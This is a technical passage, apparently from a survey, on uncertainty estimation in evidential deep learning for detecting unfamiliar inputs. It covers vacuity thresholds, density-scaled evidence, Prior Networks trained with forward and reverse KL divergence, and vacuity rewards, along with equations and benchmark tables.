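A system needs a vacuity cut-off to reject inputs, and there are two ways to set one using known data. The first is to aim for a certain accuracy. Pandey and Yu ranked CIFAR-100 test images by confidence and found that RED was right on 99.4% of the most confident fifth and 96.2% of the most confident half, compared with 76.4% overall. Someone who needs 96% accuracy could do the same with held-out known images and accept only inputs whose vacuity is below the median for those images. This accuracy holds only if new inputs come from the known classes.

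The second way is to fix the share of known inputs that the system will accept. Bao and colleagues set each method's threshold so that the method recognised 95% of the training data as known. With 1,000 known inputs, for example, this means sorting their vacuities from lowest to highest and using the 950th as the threshold. The system rejects any new input with a higher vacuity.

Training data is a poor choice for setting the threshold because training has already lowered the vacuity of those particular examples. The last epochs of EUC do little else. New inputs from the same classes will therefore tend to have higher vacuity, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data may reject well over 5% of them. Held-out examples avoid this problem but introduce some sampling error. With 1,000 of them, the true rejection rate will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%, and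 with 100, within about 2.2. No amount of known data can measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that the threshold accepts, because that share depends on how much evidence the network produces for those inputs.

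## Why known-class training can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

Known-class training does not directly control the evidence for unfamiliar inputs, because every loss in the previous section is a sum over training examples from the known classes. Two networks with the same outputs for those examples therefore have the same loss, even if one produces no evidence for any other input and the other produces a great deal.

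### Evidence where there is no data

Away from the training data, a network's evidence depends on how the function it has learned happens to continue. Consider a two-class classifier whose input is a single number. Examples of class A lie around −1 and examples of class B around 1, and the network has learned logits of −3x for A and 3x for B. With softplus evidence, it gives these outputs:

| Input x | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Vacuity |
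|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.06 |

There is no training data near 10, but the vacuity there is less than a sixth of its value at 1, in the middle of class B. With an exponential evidence function, the evidence at 10 would exceed ten trillion. Large networks can behave this way too. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so once an input has moved far enough in one direction, the logits change linearly, and often at least one of them keeps rising.

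Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, show the effect on a standard toy problem whose two classes form interlocking crescents of points. An evidential network was uncertain mainly along the boundary between the crescents and confident almost everywhere else, including at a cluster of unfamiliar points from neither class. A softmax network gave nearly the same result.

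Even among familiar inputs, the loss may give vacuity no reason to vary. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, analyse a loss that adds two terms: the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, and λ times the KL divergence of that distribution from the flat one. They prove that the expected loss is lowest when

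$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,P(k \mid x)$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class k for input x. These probabilities add up to one, so the vacuity is $K/(K + 1/\lambda)$ for every input. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, it is 0.5, whether the training set contains five similar images or five thousand. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.09. The researcher's choice of λ determines the vacuity, and the amount of data has no effect on it.

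This result assumes that the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that the penalty applies to all the evidence. Sensoy and colleagues' penalty leaves out evidence for the true class, so with clean labels the optimal amount of evidence for that class is infinite. Neither version of the penalty trains the network to produce less evidence for inputs that are rare in the training data.

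Networks trained only on known classes still detect many unfamiliar images, with AUROC values above 0.8 in several of the tests described earlier. This is probably because unfamiliar images tend to activate the learned features less strongly and so produce smaller logits. This tendency helps detection, but no term in the loss maintains it.

### Errors as substitutes for unknown inputs

DEAR, an action-recognition system, tries to supply the missing signal with a calibration term that raises the vacuity of misclassified training videos. Bao and colleagues reason that a video with high uncertainty is more likely to be misclassified, so the system can treat it as an unknown action. They criticise earlier calibration methods for relying on validation data from a shifted distribution, which they consider unrealistic for this task.

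A network that is right on 99% of 50,000 training examples has only 500 errors to learn from, and these are usually inputs that resemble more than one known class. A misclassified 4, for example, usually looks like a 9, so the network should report strong evidence for both digits, which means high dissonance and low vacuity. Training the network to raise vacuity on these errors makes it confuse conflicting evidence with a lack of evidence. It also teaches the network little about a letter or a shoe, which may resemble no digit at all or closely resemble just one.

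In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that the original evidential method mixes these signals even without such a calibration term. They suspected that the KL penalty was the cause. This penalty is large when the network misclassifies an example, and it removes evidence where classes overlap. They compared the method with two methods that train on unknown samples. Prior Networks used handwritten letters as the unknown samples, while EDL-GEN generates its own.

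Davies and colleagues trained 90 small networks on handwritten digits with the original method and repeated the experiment with the other two. For each digit, they compared the uncertainty with the recall, the share of its images that the network labelled correctly. They also gave simple classifiers only the uncertainty value and measured how often they could identify the digit. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

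| Method | Correlation of recall with uncertainty | Digit identified from uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original EDL | −0.998 | 38% |
| EDL-GEN | −0.490 | 15% |
| Prior Networks | −0.403 | 15% |

With the original method, uncertainty was higher for digits the network classified less accurately, and the fit was nearly perfect. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, was weaker at −0.85, so a few extreme cases may account for part of that fit. It was still about twice as strong as the −0.43 for each of the other two methods.

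The effect was more extreme for film reviews that the network had to label as positive or negative. A simple classifier given only the uncertainty identified the label 94.3% of the time, while the network's own accuracy was 94.0%. The uncertainty took roughly one value for each label, so it was of very little use for judging whether a particular review was unusual. For Prior Networks, which used product reviews as unknown samples, the classifier was right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

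Davies and colleagues attribute the difference to unknown samples, which train a network to lower its evidence for reasons unrelated to misclassification. This is plausible, but the three methods also have different losses, so a cleaner test would add unknown samples to the original method and change nothing else. They also report no OOD-detection scores, and a network whose uncertainty is less closely tied to its errors isn't necessarily better at recognising new inputs.

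### Unknown inputs with familiar features

The network computes evidence from the features in its last hidden layer, so an unfamiliar input with the same features as a known one gets the same evidence, whatever the loss or evidence function. DEAR's confusion of "shoot ball" with "archery" is a partial case, since videos of both often show a large area of grass. Bao and colleagues note that relying on scenery is harmless, and can even help, as long as every test video shows a known action.

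In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling a cat from a truck does not require the details that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the known features spread in each direction. This gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

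They conclude from such cases that a classifier trained on known classes is the wrong tool for detecting unknown ones. Its output can show that the choice between known labels is difficult, and its features can show that an image has an unusual representation, but neither shows whether the image comes from a different distribution.

Several experiments show that a classifier's uncertainty about an image's label is a poor measure of whether the image is unfamiliar. Some photographs in ImageNet contain objects from more than one class, so a classifier is rightly unsure how to label them. Scores based on that uncertainty separated these familiar photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores were no better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures. Across 14 image classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted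 more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

A language test gave even worse figures, but it is harder to interpret. The model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95% threshold, it accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its examples may often be correct.

The argument applies unevenly to evidential classifiers. Photographs with several objects are a problem for softmax scores, but an ideal evidential classifier would give them high dissonance and low vacuity. Li and colleagues did not test evidential classifiers, but the results for digits and film reviews suggest that real networks fall well short of this ideal. The dog example applies in full, because vacuity depends on the same features as every other score.

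Another argument is that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data from the known classes, a model would become certain of its parameters, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This argument holds for uncertainty over parameters, but not for a count of the training examples near an input, which stays at zero wherever known inputs never occur, no matter how large the training set grows.

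The best reply to the paper is that detection can be useful even without the guarantee it rules out. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, and how well it does so depends on which features the network had to learn. Muzzle shape is of little use for separating cats from vehicles, but it helps separate many kinds of animal, so a network trained on the second task is more likely to represent it. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. With features from a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Carlotti and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.97 for house numbers and 0.90 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.54 for the dogs.

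Known data alone cannot show whether a classifier's features are good enough for the inputs it will meet. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to measure what any detector could achieve with those features. Even with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC for photographs of new classes was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this gap irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear detector or one that used earlier layers might do better. The gap is still a problem for the detectors people actually use, which had larger errors and no unfamiliar images to learn from.

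### Scaling evidence by density

The main fix that does not require unknown samples is to make evidence depend on how much training data lies near the input. With n training examples, a small region of volume V around x is expected to contain about n · p(x) · V of them, where p(x) is the probability density, and a share P(k|x) of those will belong to class k. A density must integrate to one over the whole space, so it cannot be high everywhere, and evidence based on it has to become small far from the data.

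Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) built a classifier on this idea in *Posterior Network*. Yoon and Kim later developed their own version, as did Carlotti and colleagues. In the table, h stands for the features of an input and $z_k$ for the logit of class k.

| Method | What it estimates | Where | Concentration parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | A density for each class | A low-dimensional feature space, learned jointly | $1 + N_k\,p(h \mid k)$ |
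| Density Aware EDL | One density, from a Gaussian for each class | The features of a trained classifier | $\exp(s\,z_k)$, with s between 0 and 1 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | One density for all the data | Pixels or classifier features | $1 + n\,p(x)\,P(k \mid x)$ |

### Posterior Networks

A Posterior Network maps the input to a point in a low-dimensional space, and a normalizing flow for each class gives that class's density at the point. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a more complicated one while keeping the total probability at one. The evidence for class k is the class's density at the point multiplied by $N_k$, the number of training examples in the class. If a class has 5,000 examples, a density of 0.02 gives evidence of 100, and a density of 0.000002 gives 0.01.

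The evidence for a class adds up to exactly $N_k$ over the whole feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. The network can raise the evidence in one region only by lowering it in another, whereas an ordinary evidential network can raise it everywhere. They train the mapping and the flows together, with a loss that combines the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution with a small term that favours flatter distributions.

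In a direct test of extrapolation, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 received house-number images with values from 0 to 255. The Posterior Network, scored by total concentration, reached an AUPR of 0.993, while Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the variance of its predictions, reached 0.537. The Posterior Network's AUPR was much lower on correctly scaled house numbers, at 0.777.

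In an ablation on electric motor measurements, with two of the eleven classes held out as unknown, removing the flows lowered AUPR from 0.887 to 0.312. It also lowered accuracy on the known classes from 98% to 55%, so much of the drop in AUPR may have come from the network's failure to learn its basic classification task.

Charpentier and colleagues did not compare their method with the original EDL. Yoon and Kim compared published results for both on four pairs of image datasets, and the original EDL did slightly better on all four. The budget appears to have solved the problem of inputs far outside the normal range without improving detection of more ordinary unfamiliar images.

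One reason may be that the budget applies to the feature space, not the inputs. Many different images can map to the same point, and each gets the full evidence for that point. The Natural Posterior Network (2021) extends the method from class labels to other predictions, such as counts and continuous quantities, but Yoon and Kim point out that it depends just as heavily on the quality of the feature space.

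### Density Aware EDL

Yoon and Kim's Density Aware EDL (DAEDL) does not use density during training. The network trains with the original evidential loss, but its concentration parameters are $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$, without the added 1, so its expected probabilities match those of softmax. After training, Yoon and Kim fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and sum the Gaussians, weighted by class size, to get a single density.

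For a new input, they take the logarithm of the density and rescale it so that the lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Anything outside that range becomes 0 or 1. The result, s, multiplies every logit:

$$\alpha_k = \exp(s\,z_k)$$

For an input with logits of 5, 0 and 0, α is about (148, 1, 1) and the vacuity is 0.02 at s = 1. At s = 0.5, α is about (12.2, 1, 1) and the vacuity is 0.21. At s = 0, every α is 1 and the vacuity is 1, whatever the logits. However, s depends on the extremes of the training data, so a single very odd training example can lower the bottom of the range and give unfamiliar inputs a higher s.

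Yoon and Kim prove that uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the expected probabilities, rises as the density falls. They also use the total concentration as a score, but it does not always fall with the density. If all the logits are negative, every α is below 1, and reducing s raises the total.

DAEDL reached an AUPR of 0.855 against house numbers and 0.882 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.791 and 0.842 for the original EDL. How much of this came from density is less clear. DAEDL also uses spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of the network can stretch distances. Comparing networks with and without each component gives these AUPR values:

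| Version, all with exponential parameters | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Density only | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.846 | 0.875 |
| Both | 0.855 | 0.882 |

Each component alone achieves most of the improvement. Adding density to spectral normalization gains only 0.010 on house numbers, less than the standard deviation of 0.014 between runs, and 0.007 on CIFAR-100.

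### Density-informed pseudo-counts

Carlotti and colleagues separate the two jobs completely. An ordinary classifier estimates the class probabilities, a separate model estimates the density of the known data, and their product, multiplied by the size of the training set, is the evidence:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\,p(x)\,P(k \mid x)$$

This is equivalent in principle to the Posterior Network's formula, because Bayes' rule converts one into the other. But it needs only one density model instead of one per class, and it works with any classifier, including those that gradient descent cannot train, such as random forests.

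The space used for density estimation varies with the data. For handwritten digits, Carlotti and colleagues estimated the density of the raw pixels with a normalizing flow. For CIFAR-10, they fitted Gaussians to the 640 features of a trained classifier. For astronomical spectra with about 3,000 values each, they fitted Gaussians to 32 features.

On digits, the AUROC was above 0.999 against both Japanese characters and letters from many alphabets. On CIFAR-10, the figures mentioned above, 0.90 against CIFAR-100 and 0.97 against house numbers, were close to an ensemble's 0.91 and 0.96. The original EDL scored only about 0.75 on both, but it is a weak baseline because it classified just 75% of the known images correctly. Monte Carlo dropout is a fairer comparison because its accuracy was 95%, the same as the new method's. It scored 0.88 on both, so density helped a lot with house numbers and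 a little with CIFAR-100.

The formula also explains an odd result in the ablation. Since the class probabilities add up to one, the total concentration is K + n p(x), and the vacuity is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + n\,p(x)}$$

The classifier's predictions do not affect the vacuity, so removing the classifier reduced accuracy to chance but left the AUROC unchanged. Removing the density reduced the AUROC to about 0.5, because every input then had the same vacuity. The density model alone therefore ranks the inputs. The evidential output is a convenient way to combine the density model with a classifier, but the evidential loss does not contribute to detection.

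The vacuity values are harder to interpret than the ranking. The argument from counting examples multiplies the density by the volume of a small region, but the formula omits that volume, so the evidence depends on the units of the features. Doubling the values of all 640 features would divide the density by 2 to the power of 640 without changing which inputs are more familiar. A vacuity of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning without a sensible choice of scale.

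### Where density estimates fail

Densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions. Handwritten digits on a plain background are an easy case. For photographs, Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which a generative model of raw pixels could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from house numbers. They therefore work with a small number of features, and they found that using too many made performance worse. On the astronomical spectra, where the known classes were galaxies and quasars and the unknown class was stars, density-informed pseudo-counts had an AUROC of 0.68, below the ensemble's 0.74. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small effective training set and the features that stars share with the known classes.

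A better density estimate does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by making them more spherical, and detection steadily improved. They also give a one-dimensional example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution centred at 2. Scoring inputs by the true density of the known data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left gives 0.92 because it gives larger values a more suspicious score.

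This example shows that density is not the ideal score when the location of the unfamiliar inputs is known. It is weaker evidence against density when they could be anywhere. If they were centred on −2 instead, the true density would still score 0.86, and the wrong model would score 0.08. Density remains a reasonable choice for someone with no information about the unfamiliar inputs.

Density in feature space cannot help when the network gives unknown inputs features similar to those of known ones. The dogs with the features of cats would lie in a region full of training data, so all three methods would assign them plenty of evidence if they used those features. Yoon and Kim's proof that DAEDL becomes uncertain far from the training data excludes this case by assuming that inputs far from that data also have features far from the training features.

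Spectral normalization limits how much a network can magnify small differences between inputs, but it does not stop the network from mapping very different inputs to similar features. To rule that out, Yoon and Kim rely on a result for networks made of residual blocks, which add their output to their input, but their CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16, has no such blocks. Even where the result applies, its guarantee can be weak. If it allows each of ten blocks to halve distances, two inputs can end up about a thousand times closer together than they started.

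Making the known classes more compact can discard information that would have identified unfamiliar inputs, even if it leaves more room for them. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without a term that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The term improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC slightly, from 0.948 to 0.937. The detector's final stage had trained on some house-number images, and one of the three test sets also consisted of house numbers. The absolute figures therefore don't fairly measure known-class training, though both versions had the same advantage.

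Even when the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, a density estimate may obscure it by including irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of unfamiliar images. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and finding them required access to the unfamiliar images.

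## Penalising evidence on unknown samples

The unknown-sample strategy adds a loss term for auxiliary unknown samples, which are training inputs from outside the known classes. In most versions, this term increases with the evidence the network produces for these samples, so it directly penalises a high total concentration S. Published methods differ in the target output they set for unknown samples and in how strongly they penalise departures from it.

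### Prior Networks

The Prior Network of Malinin and Gales has a target Dirichlet distribution for every training input: a sharp one in the corner of the true class for a known input, and the flat one for an auxiliary sample. The loss adds up the KL divergences between the targets and the network's outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[D(t^{(y)})\,\|\,D(\alpha)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[D(1)\,\|\,D(\alpha)\right]$$

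D(α) is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α, and the target $t^{(y)}$ has β + 1 for the true class y and 1 for every other class. The target strength β is a constant chosen by the researcher, such as 100, and the weight γ sets how much the auxiliary samples count. Both this form of the target and γ come from a follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019). The 2018 loss gave the two parts equal weight. It also fixed the total concentration of the sharp target and gave each wrong class a small share of the expected probability, because a target with all its density in one corner made the loss hard to optimize. The network sets $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$ without adding 1, so its concentration parameters can fall below 1.

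In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary data. The table gives its AUROC on four collections, including LSUN (photographs of scenes) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The plain network and dropout use the entropy of the expected probabilities as the score, while the Prior Network uses differential entropy, which is highest when the Dirichlet density is spread evenly over the triangle of probability vectors.

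| Unfamiliar images | Plain network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| LSUN | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.958 |

These gains were large at the time, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 8.0% to 8.5%. The CIFAR-100 row is the easiest to explain, because those test images come from the same collection as the auxiliary samples, while the network had seen nothing from the other three test sets.

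The comparison does not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the extra data, since the plain network was not trained on CIFAR-100. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) later included a baseline that does, called outlier exposure, which trains an ordinary softmax classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on auxiliary images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary data, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.982 on TinyImageNet and 0.984 on LSUN. A Prior Network with the improved 2019 loss had 0.978 and 0.987, and a plain network had 0.889 and 0.903. On these tests, almost all of the improvement came from training on auxiliary images rather than from the Dirichlet output.

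The Dirichlet output should matter more when the known inputs are themselves hard to classify. Malinin and Gales tested this by adding heavy noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and measuring how well uncertainty still distinguished digits from letters. The AUROC of a plain network's entropy dropped from 0.988 to 0.584, while that of the Prior Network's differential entropy barely changed, from 1.000 to 0.998. But the same Prior Network's mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.223 with noise, far below chance, which means this measure usually ranked noisy digits as less familiar than letters.

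### Why the order of the KL divergence matters

KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over points drawn from P. It becomes very large if Q has almost no density where P has plenty, but regions where P has no density do not count. The 2018 loss puts the target first (forward KL), so the network has to cover every region where the target has density. Reverse KL puts the network's output first, so the network has to avoid regions where the target has little density.

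Both orders lead to the same answer when an input is clearly labelled, but to different answers when it is ambiguous. For example, a three-class network with β = 100 might receive an input that is equally likely to be class 1 or class 2. Half of the training examples like it have the target (101, 1, 1) and half have (1, 101, 1), but the network must give the same output for both.

With reverse KL, the Dirichlet distribution with the lowest average divergence from the two targets has the average of their parameters, (51, 51, 1), so S = 103. Its density has a single narrow peak halfway between the two corners, and its total concentration is the same as for a clear example.

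With forward KL, the effective target is the average of the two densities, which has a peak in each of the two corners and almost nothing between them. The best-fitting Dirichlet distribution is the one that matches the average logarithm of each class probability, so it has to satisfy

$$\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S) = (-2.61,\ -2.61,\ -5.21)$$

The solution is approximately (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), with S = 0.73. When every α is below 1, the density concentrates along the edges and in the corners, which is as close as a Dirichlet distribution can come to having two peaks.

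| Input and loss | α | S | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear known input, either loss | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.008 | −7.3 |
| Ambiguous known input, reverse KL | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.009 | −5.2 |
| Ambiguous known input, forward KL | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.73 | 0.62 | −4.3 |
| Unknown input, either loss | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.27 | −0.7 |

With forward KL, the ambiguous known input has a lower total concentration than the flat target for unknown inputs, and more than twice the mutual information. Ranking by either measure therefore makes the known input seem less familiar than an unknown one, while differential entropy ranks them correctly. This probably explains the results on noisy digits, since that network used only the forward KL loss and the noise made its known inputs ambiguous.

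Forward KL also distorts the prediction. It gives class 3 an expected probability of 0.17/0.73, or about 0.23, although no example like this one has that label. The averaged target gives class 3 a probability of about 0.01.

This collapse depends on the exponential output. In a network that uses α = e + 1, the fit stops at (1, 1, 1). This failure is milder, but the ambiguous input then gets the output meant for unknown inputs, so the network still can't distinguish the two.

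Malinin and Gales first compared forward and reverse KL divergence on three overlapping clusters of points, with auxiliary samples in a thin shell around them. Under forward KL, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. Under reverse KL, mutual information was low throughout the known region and high outside it.

On images, the largest difference was in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 error rate was 14.7% with forward KL and 7.5% with reverse KL, compared with 8.0% for a plain network. The 2018 network had avoided the problem because its loss included an ordinary cross-entropy term, which the 2019 comparison left out. Reverse KL also worked without that term on CIFAR-100, where the error rate was 28.1%, compared with 30.4% for a plain network. One likely reason forward KL nearly doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 is that the network cannot yet tell the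 classes apart early in training. People rarely find these images ambiguous, but at that stage almost all of them are ambiguous to the network, and forward KL pulls its predictions towards low concentration, with some probability on classes that are plainly wrong.

Detection improved less than accuracy did. For CIFAR-10, again with CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data, AUROC rose from 0.978 to 0.982 on SVHN, from 0.916 to 0.957 on LSUN and from 0.924 to 0.957 on TinyImageNet.

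According to Malinin and Gales, forward KL would be a sensible loss if every training input came with its true distribution over probability vectors. The problem is that each example has only a single label, and the loss has to combine many such labels into one target.

### Evidence as a known-versus-auxiliary classifier

Reverse KL has a simple solution even where known and auxiliary inputs overlap. For a known input with true class y, the divergence from the sharp target is, up to a constant,

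$$\beta\left[\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\!\left[D(\alpha)\,\|\,D(1)\right]$$

The second term penalises departures from the flat distribution. Dividing the whole loss by β gives the loss that Carlotti and colleagues analysed, with their λ equal to 1/β. If the network trains on known data alone, this loss gives every input the same vacuity.

For an auxiliary sample, the loss consists of the flatness penalty alone. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of known and auxiliary inputs at the point x, and let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class k for a known input there. The known loss then counts in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}$ and the auxiliary loss in proportion to $\gamma p_{\text{out}}$. Adding the two and dividing by their combined weight gives

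$$\beta w \sum_k \eta_k\left[\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_k)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\!\left[D(\alpha)\,\|\,D(1)\right], \qquad w = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This has the same form as the loss for known inputs, with βw in place of β, so the best output is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \beta w \eta_k$$

The evidence for class k is $\beta w \eta_k$, and the total evidence is βw. Here w is the probability an ideal two-class classifier would assign to x being a known input rather than an auxiliary one, if each auxiliary sample counted γ times. A Prior Network with reverse KL therefore learns two classifiers. One distinguishes known from auxiliary inputs and sets the total evidence, and the other divides that evidence among the classes. Malinin and Gales describe the result as a γ-dependent interpolation between the two targets.

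The vacuity is K/(K + βw). With ten classes and β = 100, it can't fall below 0.09, and it rises slowly as w decreases:

| w | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |

In this network, an input that is as likely to be auxiliary as known has a vacuity of only 0.17, which may look like confidence. Vacuity reaches 0.5 only when an input is nine times as likely to be auxiliary as known. The scale depends on β and γ, which the researcher chooses. With γ = 10 instead of 1, the first input would have w = 1/11 and a vacuity of 0.52. For an ideal network, these choices do not affect AUROC, because they leave the order of the inputs unchanged, but they change where a sensible threshold lies.

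The ratio of the two densities is the best possible score for separating known inputs from that kind of unknown input, but it doesn't measure how unusual an input is. Suppose again that known inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and the auxiliary samples follow one centred at 2, with K = 10, β = 100 and γ = 1.

| Input x | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
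| Vacuity | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Known inputs are equally rare at −3 and 3, yet the vacuity is 0.09 at −3 and 0.85 at 3. The network has learned that unknown inputs lie to the right, which doesn't help it detect new unknowns on the left. Where neither kind of training input occurs, w is zero divided by zero, and the loss leaves the evidence undetermined, as known-class training does.

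If the evidence amounts to a two-class classifier, training such a classifier on its own might work as well. Nandy and colleagues tried this by training one network only to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and comparing it with their own version of a Prior Network, which also learns the classes. They used each dataset in turn as the known data and the other as auxiliary data. The figures are AUROC values, and those for the Prior Network come from whichever uncertainty measure did best.

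| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 known, two-class | CIFAR-10 known, Prior Network | CIFAR-100 known, two-class | CIFAR-100 known, Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.848 | 0.945 |
| LSUN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.912 | 0.965 |
| Textures | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.654 | 0.852 |
| STL-10 | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.907 | 0.968 |

With CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary data, the two approaches tied on the first three collections, as expected from the density-ratio formula. With CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary data, learning the known classes helped a lot. CIFAR-10's ten classes cover fewer kinds of image, so a network can use narrow cues if it only has to separate them from CIFAR-100. Distinguishing the hundred known classes as well requires richer features, which seem to carry over to images from neither dataset. The formula doesn't account for this benefit because it describes a network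 trained on unlimited data and evaluated only on the kinds of input that data covers.

The STL-10 row should be read differently because nine of the dataset's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier should accept most of its images. The two-class network's high score of 0.937 on STL-10 means that it recognised the source of a photograph rather than its subject.

### Rewarding vacuity directly

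Zhao and colleagues took a more direct route. Their regularized evidential network keeps Sensoy and colleagues' expected squared error for the known classes and subtracts the vacuity of the auxiliary samples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\text{squared error}] - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}[u] - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{boundary}}[\mathrm{Diss}]$$

The last term rewards dissonance on known inputs near the boundary between classes, where conflicting evidence is the right output. Training minimizes the loss, so both rewards need a minus sign. The survey by Gao and colleagues has plus signs, and implementing that version would train the network to be confident on unknown samples.

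To find boundary images, Zhao and colleagues used raw pixels to identify the ten training images most similar to each image, then counted those neighbours' labels as evidence. They selected the 500 images whose neighbours' labels conflicted most. They used five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) as known classes, ships and trucks as auxiliary classes, and dogs, frogs and horses as the unfamiliar test classes. They set both λ weights to 0.01.

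On the unfamiliar classes, the network with the vacuity reward gave higher-entropy predictions than the original evidential network or a softmax classifier. The dissonance reward alone made little difference, but the two together did best. This test is fairer than one that reused trucks, because no dogs, frogs or horses appeared in training. But like Sensoy and colleagues' entropy plots, it leaves out the known images, and entropy is a poor measure for a method meant to separate vacuity from dissonance.

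In a two-dimensional example, Zhao and colleagues placed three known classes near the centre of a square and 100 auxiliary points in each of the two bottom corners. The reward raised vacuity across the whole lower part of the square, including places with no auxiliary points, but not at the top or the sides.

Rewarding vacuity also pushes least on the unknown samples that the network is most confident about. Since u = K/S, adding a unit of evidence lowers vacuity by about K/S², which is tiny when S is large. The table compares this reward with two alternatives for a ten-class network that uses the exponential evidence function, α = e + 1, and has all its evidence on one class. The figures show how strongly each term pushes that class's logit down, before any weighting.

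| Evidence on the unknown sample | Vacuity reward, −u | Reverse KL to the flat target | Logarithmic reward, −ln u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 8.9 | 0.99 |

At evidence of 990, the gradient of the KL penalty is about 900 times as large as that of the vacuity reward. A larger λ cannot fully make up for this, because it strengthens the reward at low evidence by the same factor. The vacuity reward probably works best when applied from the start of training, before the network becomes confident about the auxiliary samples. Using the logarithm of the vacuity avoids the problem, since its gradient levels off at 1 instead of approaching zero.

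### Vacuity as the probability of an unknown class

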